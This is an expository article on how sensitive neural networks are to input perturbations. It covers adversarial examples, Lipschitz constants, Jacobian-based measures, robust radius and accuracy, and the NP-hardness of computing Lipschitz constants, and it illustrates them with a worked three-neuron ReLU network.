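# How sensitive neural networks are to input perturbations, and how this relates to model complexity

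## Networks, perturbations and a small example

A neural network's sensitivity to input perturbations is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. For some inputs and some perturbations, the change in output is surprisingly large. For example, adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice can change the label a network gives a photograph. This matters for security because an attacker can design such patterns. It also matters for the theory of learning because the same networks do very well on ordinary photographs.

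Newer models are also vulnerable to small perturbations. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures in ordinary language. Changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range reduced the undefended model's performance to nearly zero.

A network's sensitivity to input perturbations may depend on its complexity. Modern networks have millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Having so many might make a network more sensitive, or a network might need the extra ones to keep its output steady when its input changes slightly. Stating either idea precisely requires some definitions.

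### Feed-forward ReLU networks

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a number called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. The activation function here is always ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A neuron is switched on when its total is positive.

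In a feed-forward network, neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The output layer also computes weighted sums and adds biases, but it applies no ReLU. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines depth as the number of hidden layers and width as the number of neurons in the largest hidden layer. The parameters are all the weights and biases, and the textbook defines a network's size as the number of nonzero parameters.

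A network that sorts inputs into classes computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. With only two classes, a single score is enough, and the output depends on whether that score is above or below a threshold.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples called the training data. People want the network to give right answers on other inputs too, so they hold back some examples as test data and measure the error on those. When the error on new data is much larger than the error on the training data, the network has overfitted.

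### The three-neuron network

The network that serves for worked examples from here on has two inputs, x1 and x2, and three hidden neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(3·x1) + ReLU(4·x2) + ReLU(−3·x1)

The network's answer is "yes" when f(x) exceeds 10 and "no" otherwise. Its weights were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not learned by training. It has depth 1, width 3 and 13 parameters (six weights and three biases in the hidden layer, three weights and one bias in the output layer). Seven of those are zero, so its size is 6 by Petersen and Zech's count of nonzero parameters.

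The neurons with weights 3 and −3 both read x1, and at most one of them is on at a time. Between them they produce 3|x1|, so the whole function is 3|x1| + 4·ReLU(x2). Which neurons are on depends only on the signs of x1 and x2. The record of which ones are on is the activation pattern, and as long as it stays the same, f is an ordinary linear function:

| Region | Neurons switched on | f(x) there | Gradient |
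|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > 0, x2 > 0 | ReLU(3·x1), ReLU(4·x2) | 3·x1 + 4·x2 | (3, 4) |
| x1 < 0, x2 > 0 | ReLU(−3·x1), ReLU(4·x2) | −3·x1 + 4·x2 | (−3, 4) |
| x1 > 0, x2 < 0 | ReLU(3·x1) | 3·x1 | (3, 0) |
| x1 < 0, x2 < 0 | ReLU(−3·x1) | −3·x1 | (−3, 0) |

The gradient in the last column gives the rate at which the output changes with each input. Where it is (3, 4), a tiny increase in x1 raises f by three times as much, and a tiny increase in x2 raises it by four times as much. As a vector, the gradient points in the direction in which f increases fastest. Its length is the rate of increase in that direction, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 in the two upper regions and 3 in the two lower ones.

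The decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) is exactly 10. In the lower half of the plane, it consists of two vertical lines, at x1 = 10/3 and x1 = −10/3. In the upper half, two sloping lines rise from the tops of these and meet at (0, 2.5). The "no" inputs lie between the vertical lines and below the sloping ones, in a region that extends downwards without limit.

A network with several outputs has a gradient for each output, and the Jacobian is the matrix with these gradients as its rows. For f, which has one output, the Jacobian is the gradient written as a single row. On the lines where two regions meet, f has a kink and no gradient in the ordinary sense. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a survey of the largest ratio of output change to input change, handles kinks with a generalised gradient, which contains the limits of the gradients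 at nearby points and all vectors between them. Where x1 = 0 and x2 is positive, the generalised gradient of f contains every vector on the line segment from (−3, 4) to (3, 4).

The spectral norm measures the size of a matrix. It is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The hidden weights of the example form a matrix with rows (3, 0), (0, 4) and (−3, 0). This matrix turns the vector (1, 0) into (3, 0, −3), whose length is √18, or about 4.24, and it turns (0, 1) into (0, 4, 0), whose length is 4. No vector of length 1 ends up longer than √18, so that is the spectral norm. It exceeds the largest single weight, 4, because the first input feeds two neurons.

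### Measuring a perturbation

A perturbation is a list of changes, one for each input. Its Euclidean norm, or geometric length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its maximum norm is the largest single change, ignoring sign. The perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has Euclidean norm 0.5 and maximum norm 0.4.

The two norms hardly differ with two inputs but can differ greatly with many. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.25 gives a perturbation with maximum norm 0.25 and Euclidean norm 0.25 × √784 = 7. A limit on the maximum norm allows a small change to every pixel, while a limit on the Euclidean norm allows a large change to a few pixels. Neither norm quite matches how people see differences between images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry,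 Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the maximum norm and left fuller notions of visual similarity to later research.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that is limited in size and chosen to alter the network's output as much as possible or to cause an error. An attack finds one by adjusting the input while holding the weights fixed, the reverse of what training does.

In the example, the input (1, 1) has a score of 3 + 4 = 7, so the answer is "no", and the score has to rise by 3 to reach the threshold. The gradient there has length 5, so the shortest route to the boundary follows the gradient for a distance of 3/5 = 0.6. That is the perturbation (0.36, 0.48), and the score at (1.36, 1.48) is 4.08 + 5.92 = 10. Any further step in that direction changes the answer to "yes". The perturbation (0.48, −0.36) has the same length but is perpendicular to the gradient, so the score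 at (1.48, 0.64) is still 7.

The best direction also depends on the norm. The maximum norm measures only the larger of the two changes, so the attacker does best to raise both inputs equally, and an increase of 3/7 (about 0.43) is enough.

Petersen and Zech prove more generally that, for ReLU networks, the distance an attacker needs is the gap between score and threshold divided by the length of the gradient, provided that the boundary comes before the next kink. They call an altered input an adversarial example only if it lies close to the original, has the same true class, and is misclassified when the original was classified correctly. So (1.37, 1.49) is an adversarial example for the three-neuron network if the point's true class is "no". If the true class changes at the same place as the network's answer, the point is not an adversarial example, because the network has classified it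 correctly.

### The discovery of 2013

Petersen and Zech trace the first report of this behaviour in image classification to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, December 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples". Given an image and a chosen wrong label, the researchers searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would make the network assign that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They repeatedly found changes that are very hard to see. In the paper's best-known pictures, the network labels a row of assorted photographs correctly, but labels them all "ostrich" after such changes.

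Two further observations by Szegedy and colleagues made the finding hard to dismiss as an accident of one network. An image altered to fool one network often fooled another with a different architecture, or one trained on different examples. Simple linear classifiers, which have no hidden layer, were also vulnerable.

They also found that random noise does far less damage than their perturbations of the same size. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) later explained why for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. An input can move farther in a random direction than in the worst direction before its classification changes, by a factor that grows like the square root of the number of input dimensions. This is because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, as (0.48, −0.36) was exactly in the example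 above. Robustness to random noise is therefore poor evidence of robustness to adversarial perturbations.

### Too complex, or too simple?

A network's size alone does not determine its sensitivity. If we add a fourth neuron to the example and give its output a weight of zero, the network is larger but its outputs stay the same. Claims that link complexity to sensitivity must therefore be about either the networks that training tends to produce or the best that any network of a given size could do.

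One intuitive explanation for neural networks' sensitivity to perturbations is that they are overparameterised, meaning they have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data. The data don't constrain such a network's output between the training points, so it may change sharply there. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) suggests that this is a form of overfitting, in which the decision boundaries of trained networks are overly complicated and pass close to almost every training point. Szegedy and colleagues similarly suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets scattered densely through the space of inputs. Random sampling would almost never hit a pocket, but a deliberate search would find one near almost any image. On this view, a simpler or more strongly regularised network should be less sensitive to perturbations.

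Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that models are vulnerable because they are too linear. Suppose a linear score has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. If every input moves by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n, while the maximum norm of the perturbation stays at ε however large n is. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, and ε = 0.25, the rise is 0.25 × 784 = 196 times the average weight magnitude. They tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent, even though a linear model has no sharp bends or hidden pockets.

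Transfer between networks is also evidence against the pockets explanation. Different networks make the same mistakes on the same altered images, which would be odd if each network's function were highly irregular in its own way. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily in one adversarial direction, they found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers. Complexity may still make the effect worse, but these findings show that it is not necessary for it.

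A simple model may instead be too rigid to keep its boundary away from the data. Fawzi and colleagues give an example in which each image contains one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other, and images with a vertical line are very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the pixels, but a faint change in brightness then flips its output, and no other perfect linear classifier is more robust. In their example with four pixels, a quadratic classifier (one that also uses products of pairs of pixels) can detect the line's direction, so an attacker has to alter the line visibly to flip the output.

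Mądry and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a picture. A straight line separates two groups of points. Each point is then replaced by a small square, the set of all inputs within a given maximum-norm distance of it. The line cuts through some of the squares, and a boundary that avoids them all has to wind between them. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) explicitly hypothesized that robust classification may need more complex classifiers than ordinary classification does. He constructed tasks for which this is true. In these tasks, a simple classifier is accurate even under random noise, but every simple classifier fails under attack, while a more complex one succeeds. The tasks show that this can happen, but not whether it happens with photographs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review from the same year,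 listed boundaries that are too flat, too curved or too inflexible as rival explanations, with no consensus on which is right.

Even if the extra capacity is necessary, it may not be enough. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with a sufficiently wide hidden layer, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that gives different outputs for different training points and stays flat around each one. But ordinary training rewards only correct answers on the training data, so it doesn't favor functions that are also flat around those points.

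## Different meanings of sensitivity

Researchers define sensitivity in several ways, and the same change to a network can raise its sensitivity under one definition and lower it under another. The definitions differ in which inputs they cover and in whether they include changes in the score that leave the answer the same. The choice of inputs matters because a function can be flat around every training point and still climb steeply between them.

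### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs, over all pairs of inputs. (Strictly, it is the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds, since there may be no pair that attains it.) *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) defines it for any norm on the inputs and any norm on the outputs. The constant is global when the inputs can come from anywhere, and local when both must lie in a given region, such as a small ball around one photograph.

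For the three-neuron network and Euclidean length, the global constant is 5. The inputs (1, 1) and (1.6, 1.8) are a distance of 1 apart and have scores of 7 and 12, so their ratio is 5, and no pair has a higher one. Among inputs with negative x2, the score is 3|x1|, so the local constant is 3.

Nobody could check every pair, but for a smooth function the gradient gives the same number. Consider a function with one output and follow the straight line from an input x to an input y. Over each short step, the output changes by at most the size of the gradient times the length of the step. The total change is therefore at most the largest gradient size times the distance from x to y, so no pair's ratio can exceed the largest gradient size. The ratio can also come as close to that size as one likes: start where the gradient is largest and take a very short step in the direction of fastest increase.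 The Lipschitz constant L is therefore

L = sup ‖∇f(x)‖∗

where "sup" means the smallest upper bound over all inputs x, and the asterisk marks the dual norm.

The dual norm is needed because a step of size 1 means something different in each norm. For a gradient g, the dual norm is the largest value of g·v (the sum of the products of matching entries) over all perturbations v of norm 1 or less. Under the Euclidean norm, the best v points along the gradient, and the dual norm is the gradient's ordinary length. Under the maximum norm, the best v changes every input by 1 in whichever direction raises the output, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For the gradient (3, 4), that sum is 7. The three-neuron network thus has a Lipschitz constant of 5 under the Euclidean norm and 7 under the maximum norm, so a Lipschitz constant means little unless the norm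 is stated. The linear explanation of adversarial examples by Goodfellow and colleagues relies on the same sum.

Luo and colleagues point out that the equality requires a convex domain, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. In a horseshoe-shaped region, the two tips may be close together while any path between them within the region is long. The output could then differ greatly between the tips even though the gradient is small everywhere.

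### Functions with kinks

The formula above doesn't cover ReLU networks, because they have no gradient at their kinks and often have several outputs. Jordan and Dimakis extend it to every function with a finite Lipschitz constant by replacing the gradient with the generalised Jacobian, the counterpart of the generalised gradient for functions with several outputs. The Lipschitz constant is then the largest size of any matrix in the generalised Jacobian at any point of the region. A matrix's size here is the most it can stretch a perturbation of norm 1, which is the spectral norm when lengths are Euclidean.

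The proof uses two facts. First, a function with a finite Lipschitz constant has an ordinary derivative almost everywhere (Rademacher's theorem), so the kinks take up no volume. Second, the extra matrices at a kink are weighted averages of nearby Jacobians, so their norms cannot exceed the largest norm among those Jacobians. In the example, the vectors in the generalised gradient at (0, 1) have lengths between 4 and 5, and only (−3, 4) and (3, 4), the ordinary gradients on either side of the kink, have length 5. The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is therefore the largest Jacobian norm among its linear pieces.

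Automatic differentiation, the method used by libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, can return the wrong derivative at a kink. It works through a program one operation at a time and combines the slopes by the chain rule. Both libraries give ReLU a slope of 0 at zero. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function, whose slope is 1 everywhere, as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At x = 0, PyTorch returns a slope of 2 because both ReLU terms contribute 0. A search for the largest gradient that included this point would estimate the function's Lipschitz constant as 2, twice its true value.

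Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, had already found versions of the identity function for which the libraries return derivatives of 0 and 10 at zero. No other fixed slope for ReLU at zero would solve this problem. A slope of 1/2 gives the right derivative for all the versions so far, but ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) is also the identity function, and it requires a slope of (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62.

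Jordan and Dimakis prove that the problem disappears for networks in "general position". With two inputs, this means that each neuron switches on or off along lines, two neurons switch together only at isolated points, and three never switch together. Almost every choice of weights and biases satisfies the condition. The three-neuron network does not, because its first and third neurons both switch along the line x1 = 0. At (0, 1), automatic differentiation still returns an element of the generalised gradient, (0, 4). But if the third neuron's output weight were −1 instead of 1, the first and third neurons' contributions would sum to 3·x1, and automatic differentiation would return a slope of 0 in the x1 direction instead of the correct value, 3.

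Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, later proved that if every layer has its own biases, automatic differentiation always returns either the true derivative or a generalised one. But their theorem is about derivatives with respect to the parameters, while sensitivity concerns derivatives with respect to the inputs.

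### Averages over directions and over data

The Lipschitz constant depends only on the worst input and the worst direction. Most large experiments use a milder measure based on the Jacobian norm at particular inputs.

The Jacobian norm at an input is the size of the matrix of derivatives there. The spectral norm measures the response in the direction where the output changes most. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and shows that it measures an average over directions. Suppose each coordinate of the input receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and a tiny variance ε. The expected squared change in the output is then approximately ε times the squared Frobenius norm, because the cross terms average to zero.

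When a network has a single output, the spectral and Frobenius norms of its Jacobian both equal the length of the gradient, but the worst-case and typical responses still differ. If the gradient is (3, 4), a perturbation of length 1 along it changes the output by 5. A perturbation of length 1 in a random direction changes the output by a root mean square of 5/√2, or about 3.5. With 784 inputs and a gradient of the same length, this typical change would be 5/28, or about 0.18.

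The next step is to average over data. Novak and colleagues average the Frobenius norm over test images, and they differentiate the class probabilities, which a function called softmax computes from the scores. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, differentiate the scores themselves, square the Frobenius norm and average it over the training data. They call the result geometric complexity:

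GC = (1/N) · Σ ‖J(x)‖²

where N is the number of training inputs, the sum runs over all of them, and J(x) is the Jacobian of the scores at x. In a ReLU network, each linear piece contributes its squared norm in proportion to the share of the data that falls in it. If half the data for the three-neuron network have positive x2 and half negative, the average gradient length is (5 + 3)/2 = 4 and the geometric complexity is (25 + 9)/2 = 17. If all the data have negative x2, the figures drop to 3 and 9, although the function and its Lipschitz constant of 5 are the same as before.

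Dherin and colleagues prove that geometric complexity is at most the squared Lipschitz constant times the smaller of the network's input and output dimensions. Geometric complexity does not limit the Lipschitz constant in the same way, because a network can be very steep where there is no data. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, therefore warn against drawing conclusions about the Lipschitz constant from an average. They define an "effective" Lipschitz constant as the largest Jacobian norm in and around the region where data occur. This is still a worst case, but it ignores inputs that the network will never receive.

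Geometric complexity is closely related to the Dirichlet energy, an older measure of how much a function varies over its whole domain. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) treats the average over training points as an estimate of that energy, since integrating over every possible input is not feasible for a large network. But training points are not spread evenly over the input space, so the average gives most weight to regions where data are dense. *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (2024) allows for this by defining a "theoretical" version of geometric complexity as an expectation over the data distribution.

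### Changes of activation pattern

A ReLU network can also respond to an input change by switching from one linear piece to another. To measure this, Novak and colleagues slide a test image sideways until it returns to its starting position, which traces a closed path through input space. They record the activation pattern at equally spaced points along the path and count how many neurons switch on or off between one point and the next.

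In the example, a circle around the origin crosses the lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 twice each. One neuron switches off and another switches on at each crossing of x1 = 0, and one neuron switches at each crossing of x2 = 0, so the count is 6. If the sample points are too far apart, a neuron may switch on and off again between two of them, which makes the count too low.

Novak and colleagues compare the count to curvature because it measures how often the slope changes, whereas the Jacobian norm measures how steep the slope is. Neither determines the other. A linear function has a count of zero however steep it is, and a network whose output weights are all nearly zero may have a very high count but barely respond to any perturbation.

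### Response to random noise

Noise sensitivity has two meanings in the literature. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) uses it for the size of the output change when random noise is added in proportion to the length of the input. It is measured as the expected squared change in the output divided by the squared length of the output. For a matrix M and Gaussian noise of variance 1, this equals ‖M‖²·‖x‖²/‖Mx‖², with the Frobenius norm for M and Euclidean length for the vectors. The value is low when the matrix stretches the input x much more than it stretches a typical direction.

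At the input (2, 2), the score of the three-neuron network is 6 + 8 = 14 and the input has length √8, about 2.83. Noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of that length, 0.283 for each input, changes the score by about 5 × 0.283 = 1.41, or 10 per cent of the score. Arora and colleagues square this fraction in their measure, which gives 0.01.

The other meaning of sensitivity is how likely a perturbation is to change the network's answer. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (Araya, Datres and Kutyniok, 2025) studies networks whose inputs are lists of +1s and −1s. It defines noise sensitivity as the probability that the answer changes when each entry of a random input is flipped with a small probability. The same idea applies to the example, with Gaussian noise instead of flips. At (2, 2), the score has to fall by 4 to reach the threshold. This is 2.8 times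 the typical change of 1.41, so the noise changes the answer only about once in 400 tries.

A function can be robust to random changes in its input and still be easy to attack. For example, suppose a rule copies the first entry of a binary list. If 1 per cent of the entries flip at random, the answer changes 1 per cent of the time, however long the list is. But an attacker can always reverse the answer by flipping only the first entry.

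### The robust radius

The robust radius is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) write it as a minimisation problem like the one that Szegedy and colleagues tried to solve for each image, except that the new input can belong to any other class, not just a chosen one.

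One can also limit the directions that an attacker may use. For a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that uniform random noise had to be at least 15 times larger than the worst-case perturbation to do damage. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied an attacker who can search freely within m randomly chosen directions out of d. Within those directions, the distance to the boundary is about √(d/m) times the robust radius, so an attacker with 1 per cent of the directions needs a perturbation only about ten times longer than the shortest one. The result also holds for nonlinear classifiers if their decision boundaries are flat enough.

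The Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the radius. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, an attacker must move the input by at least the output margin divided by L. With several classes, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) takes the gap between the predicted class's score and each rival's, divides it by the Lipschitz constant of that gap, and uses the smallest result. When only the constant for the whole list of scores is known, Luo and colleagues divide the margin by √2·L, because one score may fall while another rises.

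Hein and Andriushchenko improve the bound by using a local constant. Let L(R) be the largest gradient size within distance R of the input. No perturbation shorter than both R and margin/L(R) can change the answer. The cap at R is necessary because L(R) only bounds the gradient within that distance. Choosing R to make the guaranteed distance as long as possible gives the best bound. They prove this for smooth classifiers by adding up the gradient along a straight line, as above, and the argument extends to ReLU networks through the generalised Jacobian.

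Four inputs to the three-neuron network, with Euclidean distances, show how the bounds compare:

| Input | Score | Answer | Margin | Bound from global constant | Bound from local constant | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 14 | yes | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (4, −1) | 12 | yes | 2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| (1, 1) | 7 | no | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | no | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |

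At (2, 2), the gradient has length 5 all the way to the boundary, so both bounds are exact. At (4, −1), the margin is 2, and the global constant guarantees a distance of only 2/5 = 0.4. But the gradient has length 3 everywhere within a distance of 1, so the local constant guarantees 2/3, which is the true distance to the boundary line x1 = 10/3.

At (0, −1), even the local bound is smaller than the true distance to the nearest "yes" inputs. These lie up and to the side, just beyond (1.68, 1.24), and the route to them starts in the lower half of the plane, where the score rises slowly. Any ball large enough to give a useful bound also includes part of the upper half, where the gradient has length 5, and the bound is calculated as if the score rose that steeply along the whole route.

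### Robust accuracy

The robust radius describes a network at a single input. To describe the whole network, researchers usually fix a limit ε on the size of perturbations and count the test inputs that meet a robustness condition. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) calls a network locally robust at an input if it gives the same answer for every input within distance ε. Ideally, researchers would know the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and at which it is locally robust.

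That share is hard to obtain exactly, so researchers estimate it with two figures. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. It can overestimate the true share, because a better attack might cause more errors. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a proof rules out errors from any perturbation within the limit, and it can be an underestimate because the proof may use a loose bound.

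Suppose the four inputs in the table are the test set and the network classifies them all correctly. If the perturbation size is limited to 0.5, no attack can succeed, so the true robust accuracy is 100 per cent. The global Lipschitz constant certifies three of the four inputs, or 75 per cent, and the local constants certify all four. If the limit is 0.7, a perfect attack changes the network's answers at (4, −1) and (1, 1), which reduces robust accuracy to 50 per cent. An attack that tried only a few random directions might change neither answer, and the measured robust accuracy would then still be 100 per cent.

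Robust accuracy, unlike all the measures before it, requires the true labels. A network that outputs "no" for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero and an infinite robust radius everywhere, but its robust accuracy is only the share of test inputs whose true label is "no".

### Two hard cases

An example is a network with one input, x, between 0 and 1. Its score is 0 up to x = 0.9, rises to 1 over the next 0.001, and stays there. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute this score: 1000·ReLU(x − 0.9) − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.901). The answer is "yes" when the score exceeds 0.5.

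The Lipschitz constant is 1,000, while the average slope over the interval is 1. The average squared slope is 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000. Khromov and Singh's average, which uses the unsquared slope, therefore differs from geometric complexity by a factor of a thousand on this function, although they describe the two as equivalent. An average over a small dataset is also unreliable. If 100 training inputs are spread at random over the interval, there is about a 90 per cent chance that all of them miss the steep stretch, and then both averages are zero.

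This steepness hardly helps an attacker. The input 0.3 is about 0.6 from the decision boundary. The global constant guarantees a distance of only 0.5/1000 = 0.0005, while a local constant guarantees 0.6. If perturbations are at most 0.01, only the 2 per cent of inputs nearest the boundary are at risk. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier looks much like this function, with large flat regions and sharp transitions between classes. A high global Lipschitz constant is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is fragile.

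For the second case, we multiply the output weights of the three-neuron network by ten and raise its threshold from 10 to 100. Every answer and every robust radius stays the same. The Lipschitz constant rises from 5 to 50, but the margins also grow tenfold, so the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant is unchanged. At (2, 2), for example, it was 4/5 and is now 40/50.

Class probabilities behave differently. Suppose the network converts z, the score minus the threshold, into a probability of "yes" using the usual formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At (2, 2), the gradient of that probability has a length of about 0.09 before the change and practically zero after it, because the probability is then so close to 1 that small changes in the input barely affect it. At the decision boundary, the length rises from 1.25 to 12.5. The change therefore increases the Jacobian norm of the score at (2, 2) but decreases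 that of the probability, although no decision has changed.

Lipschitz constants and Jacobian norms are therefore evidence about an attacker's chances only in combination with margins. The other measures do not depend on the scale of the scores:

| Measure | Question it answers | Effect of multiplying scores and threshold by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz constant | How fast can the output change anywhere? | Ten times larger |
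| Local Lipschitz constant | How fast can it change near this input? | Ten times larger |
| Average Jacobian norm of the scores | How strongly do the scores respond around typical data? | Ten times larger (geometric complexity: a hundred times) |
| Activation-pattern changes | How often does the slope change along this path? | None |
| Noise sensitivity | How much does random noise alter the output, relative to its size, or how often does it alter the answer? | None |
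| Robust radius | How far is this input from a different answer? | None |
| Robust accuracy | How many test inputs survive the attacks tried, up to a given size? | None |

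## Why worst-case sensitivity is hard to compute exactly

The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the largest gradient size among its linear pieces. The three-neuron network has only four pieces, but a network with a few hundred neurons can have more than any computer could list. There might still be a fast way to compute the constant without listing every piece, just as sorting a hundred names doesn't require trying every order. The evidence against such a method comes from complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

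### The longest sum of weight vectors

The difficulty already appears in networks with one hidden layer, no biases and only positive output weights. We can assume that every output weight is 1, because multiplying a neuron's input weights by its output weight and setting the output weight to 1 leaves the function unchanged. The gradient at an input is then the sum of the weight vectors of the active neurons, so no gradient can be longer than the longest sum of any subset of the weight vectors.

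*Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant equals this longest sum. Suppose the longest sum has length R, and the input moves a distance of 1 from the origin in its direction. Before ReLU, the totals of the neurons in the subset then add up to R. ReLU can only raise that figure, since it replaces negative totals with zero, and the other neurons contribute zero or more. The output therefore rises from 0 to at least R over a distance of 1.

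The three-neuron network has the weight vectors (3, 0), (0, 4) and (−3, 0), which have eight subsets:

| Weight vectors in the subset | Sum | Length |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| (0, 4) | (0, 4) | 4 |
| (−3, 0) | (−3, 0) | 3 |
| (3, 0), (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 |
| (0, 4), (−3, 0) | (−3, 4) | 5 |
| (3, 0), (−3, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| all three | (0, 4) | 4 |

The maximum is 5, as before. Only four of the subsets correspond to linear pieces (for example, the first and third neurons are never on together), but we don't need to know which four, because the others cannot exceed the maximum.

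A network's n hidden neurons have 2ⁿ subsets, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100. At a billion subsets per second, a computer would need about 40 trillion years to check them all for 100 neurons.

Simple rules for choosing the subset fail because how much each vector adds to the sum's length depends on which others are chosen. For example, given the vectors (5, 0), (−3, 3) and (−3, −3), a rule that starts with the longest vector and adds another only if it makes the sum longer will stop at (5, 0), which has length 5. But the other two vectors add up to (−6, 0), which has length 6.

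The hard cases have many weight vectors that partly cancel one another. If no two vectors form an angle of more than 90 degrees, adding a vector never shortens the sum, so the longest sum includes all of them and is easy to find even with a million neurons. Changing the −3 in the example to 3 gives such a network, with a constant of √(6² + 4²), or about 7.2.

### NP-hardness

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

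A reduction proves that a problem is NP-hard by translating every case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new one, in polynomial time and with matching answers. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) uses a reduction that also gives a simple picture of subset sums. It starts from the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them.

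Each edge has an arbitrary direction, and each vertex has a vector with one entry per edge. The entry is 1 if the edge starts at that vertex, −1 if it ends there and 0 otherwise. In the sum of one group's vectors, the entry for an edge inside that group is 0 because its 1 and −1 cancel. The entry is also 0 for an edge inside the other group, and it is 1 or −1 for an edge between the groups. The squared length of the sum is therefore the number of edges between the groups.

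Li and colleagues apply this to a type of optimisation problem used in control engineering, but the same vectors can serve as the weights of a one-hidden-layer network. The network's squared Lipschitz constant is then the size of the largest cut. For a triangle, the weight vectors are (1, 0, −1), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Each vector has length √2, as does the sum of any two. The square of this length is 2, which is the largest number of edges that can be cut by dividing a triangle's vertices into two groups. Approximating the largest cut within a factor below 17/16 is NP-hard, so approximating these networks' Lipschitz constants within a factor below √(17/16), or about 1.03, is also NP-hard.

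The first proof for neural networks came from Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*. They started from another NP-hard problem, which is to maximise a convex quadratic function of n variables when each variable must lie between 0 and 1. Their reduction has three steps:

1. Write the quadratic function as a sum of squares, Σ (hᵢ·σ)², where σ is the list of variables. Make the vectors hᵢ the columns of the hidden layer's weight matrix, and set every output weight to 1.
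2. Let σ record which neurons are on (1) or off (0). The entries of the gradient are then the numbers hᵢ·σ, so its squared length is the quadratic function.
3. Show that nothing is lost in translation. A convex function reaches its maximum over the cube of allowed values at a corner, where every variable is 0 or 1. The matrix also has full rank, so some input produces each pattern of neurons.

For the weights of the three-neuron network, the quadratic function is 9(σ1 − σ3)² + 16·σ2². Its maximum is 25, when the second neuron and exactly one of the others are on, and the square root of 25 is the Lipschitz constant. (This small example doesn't have full rank, but the subset-sum theorem covers it anyway.)

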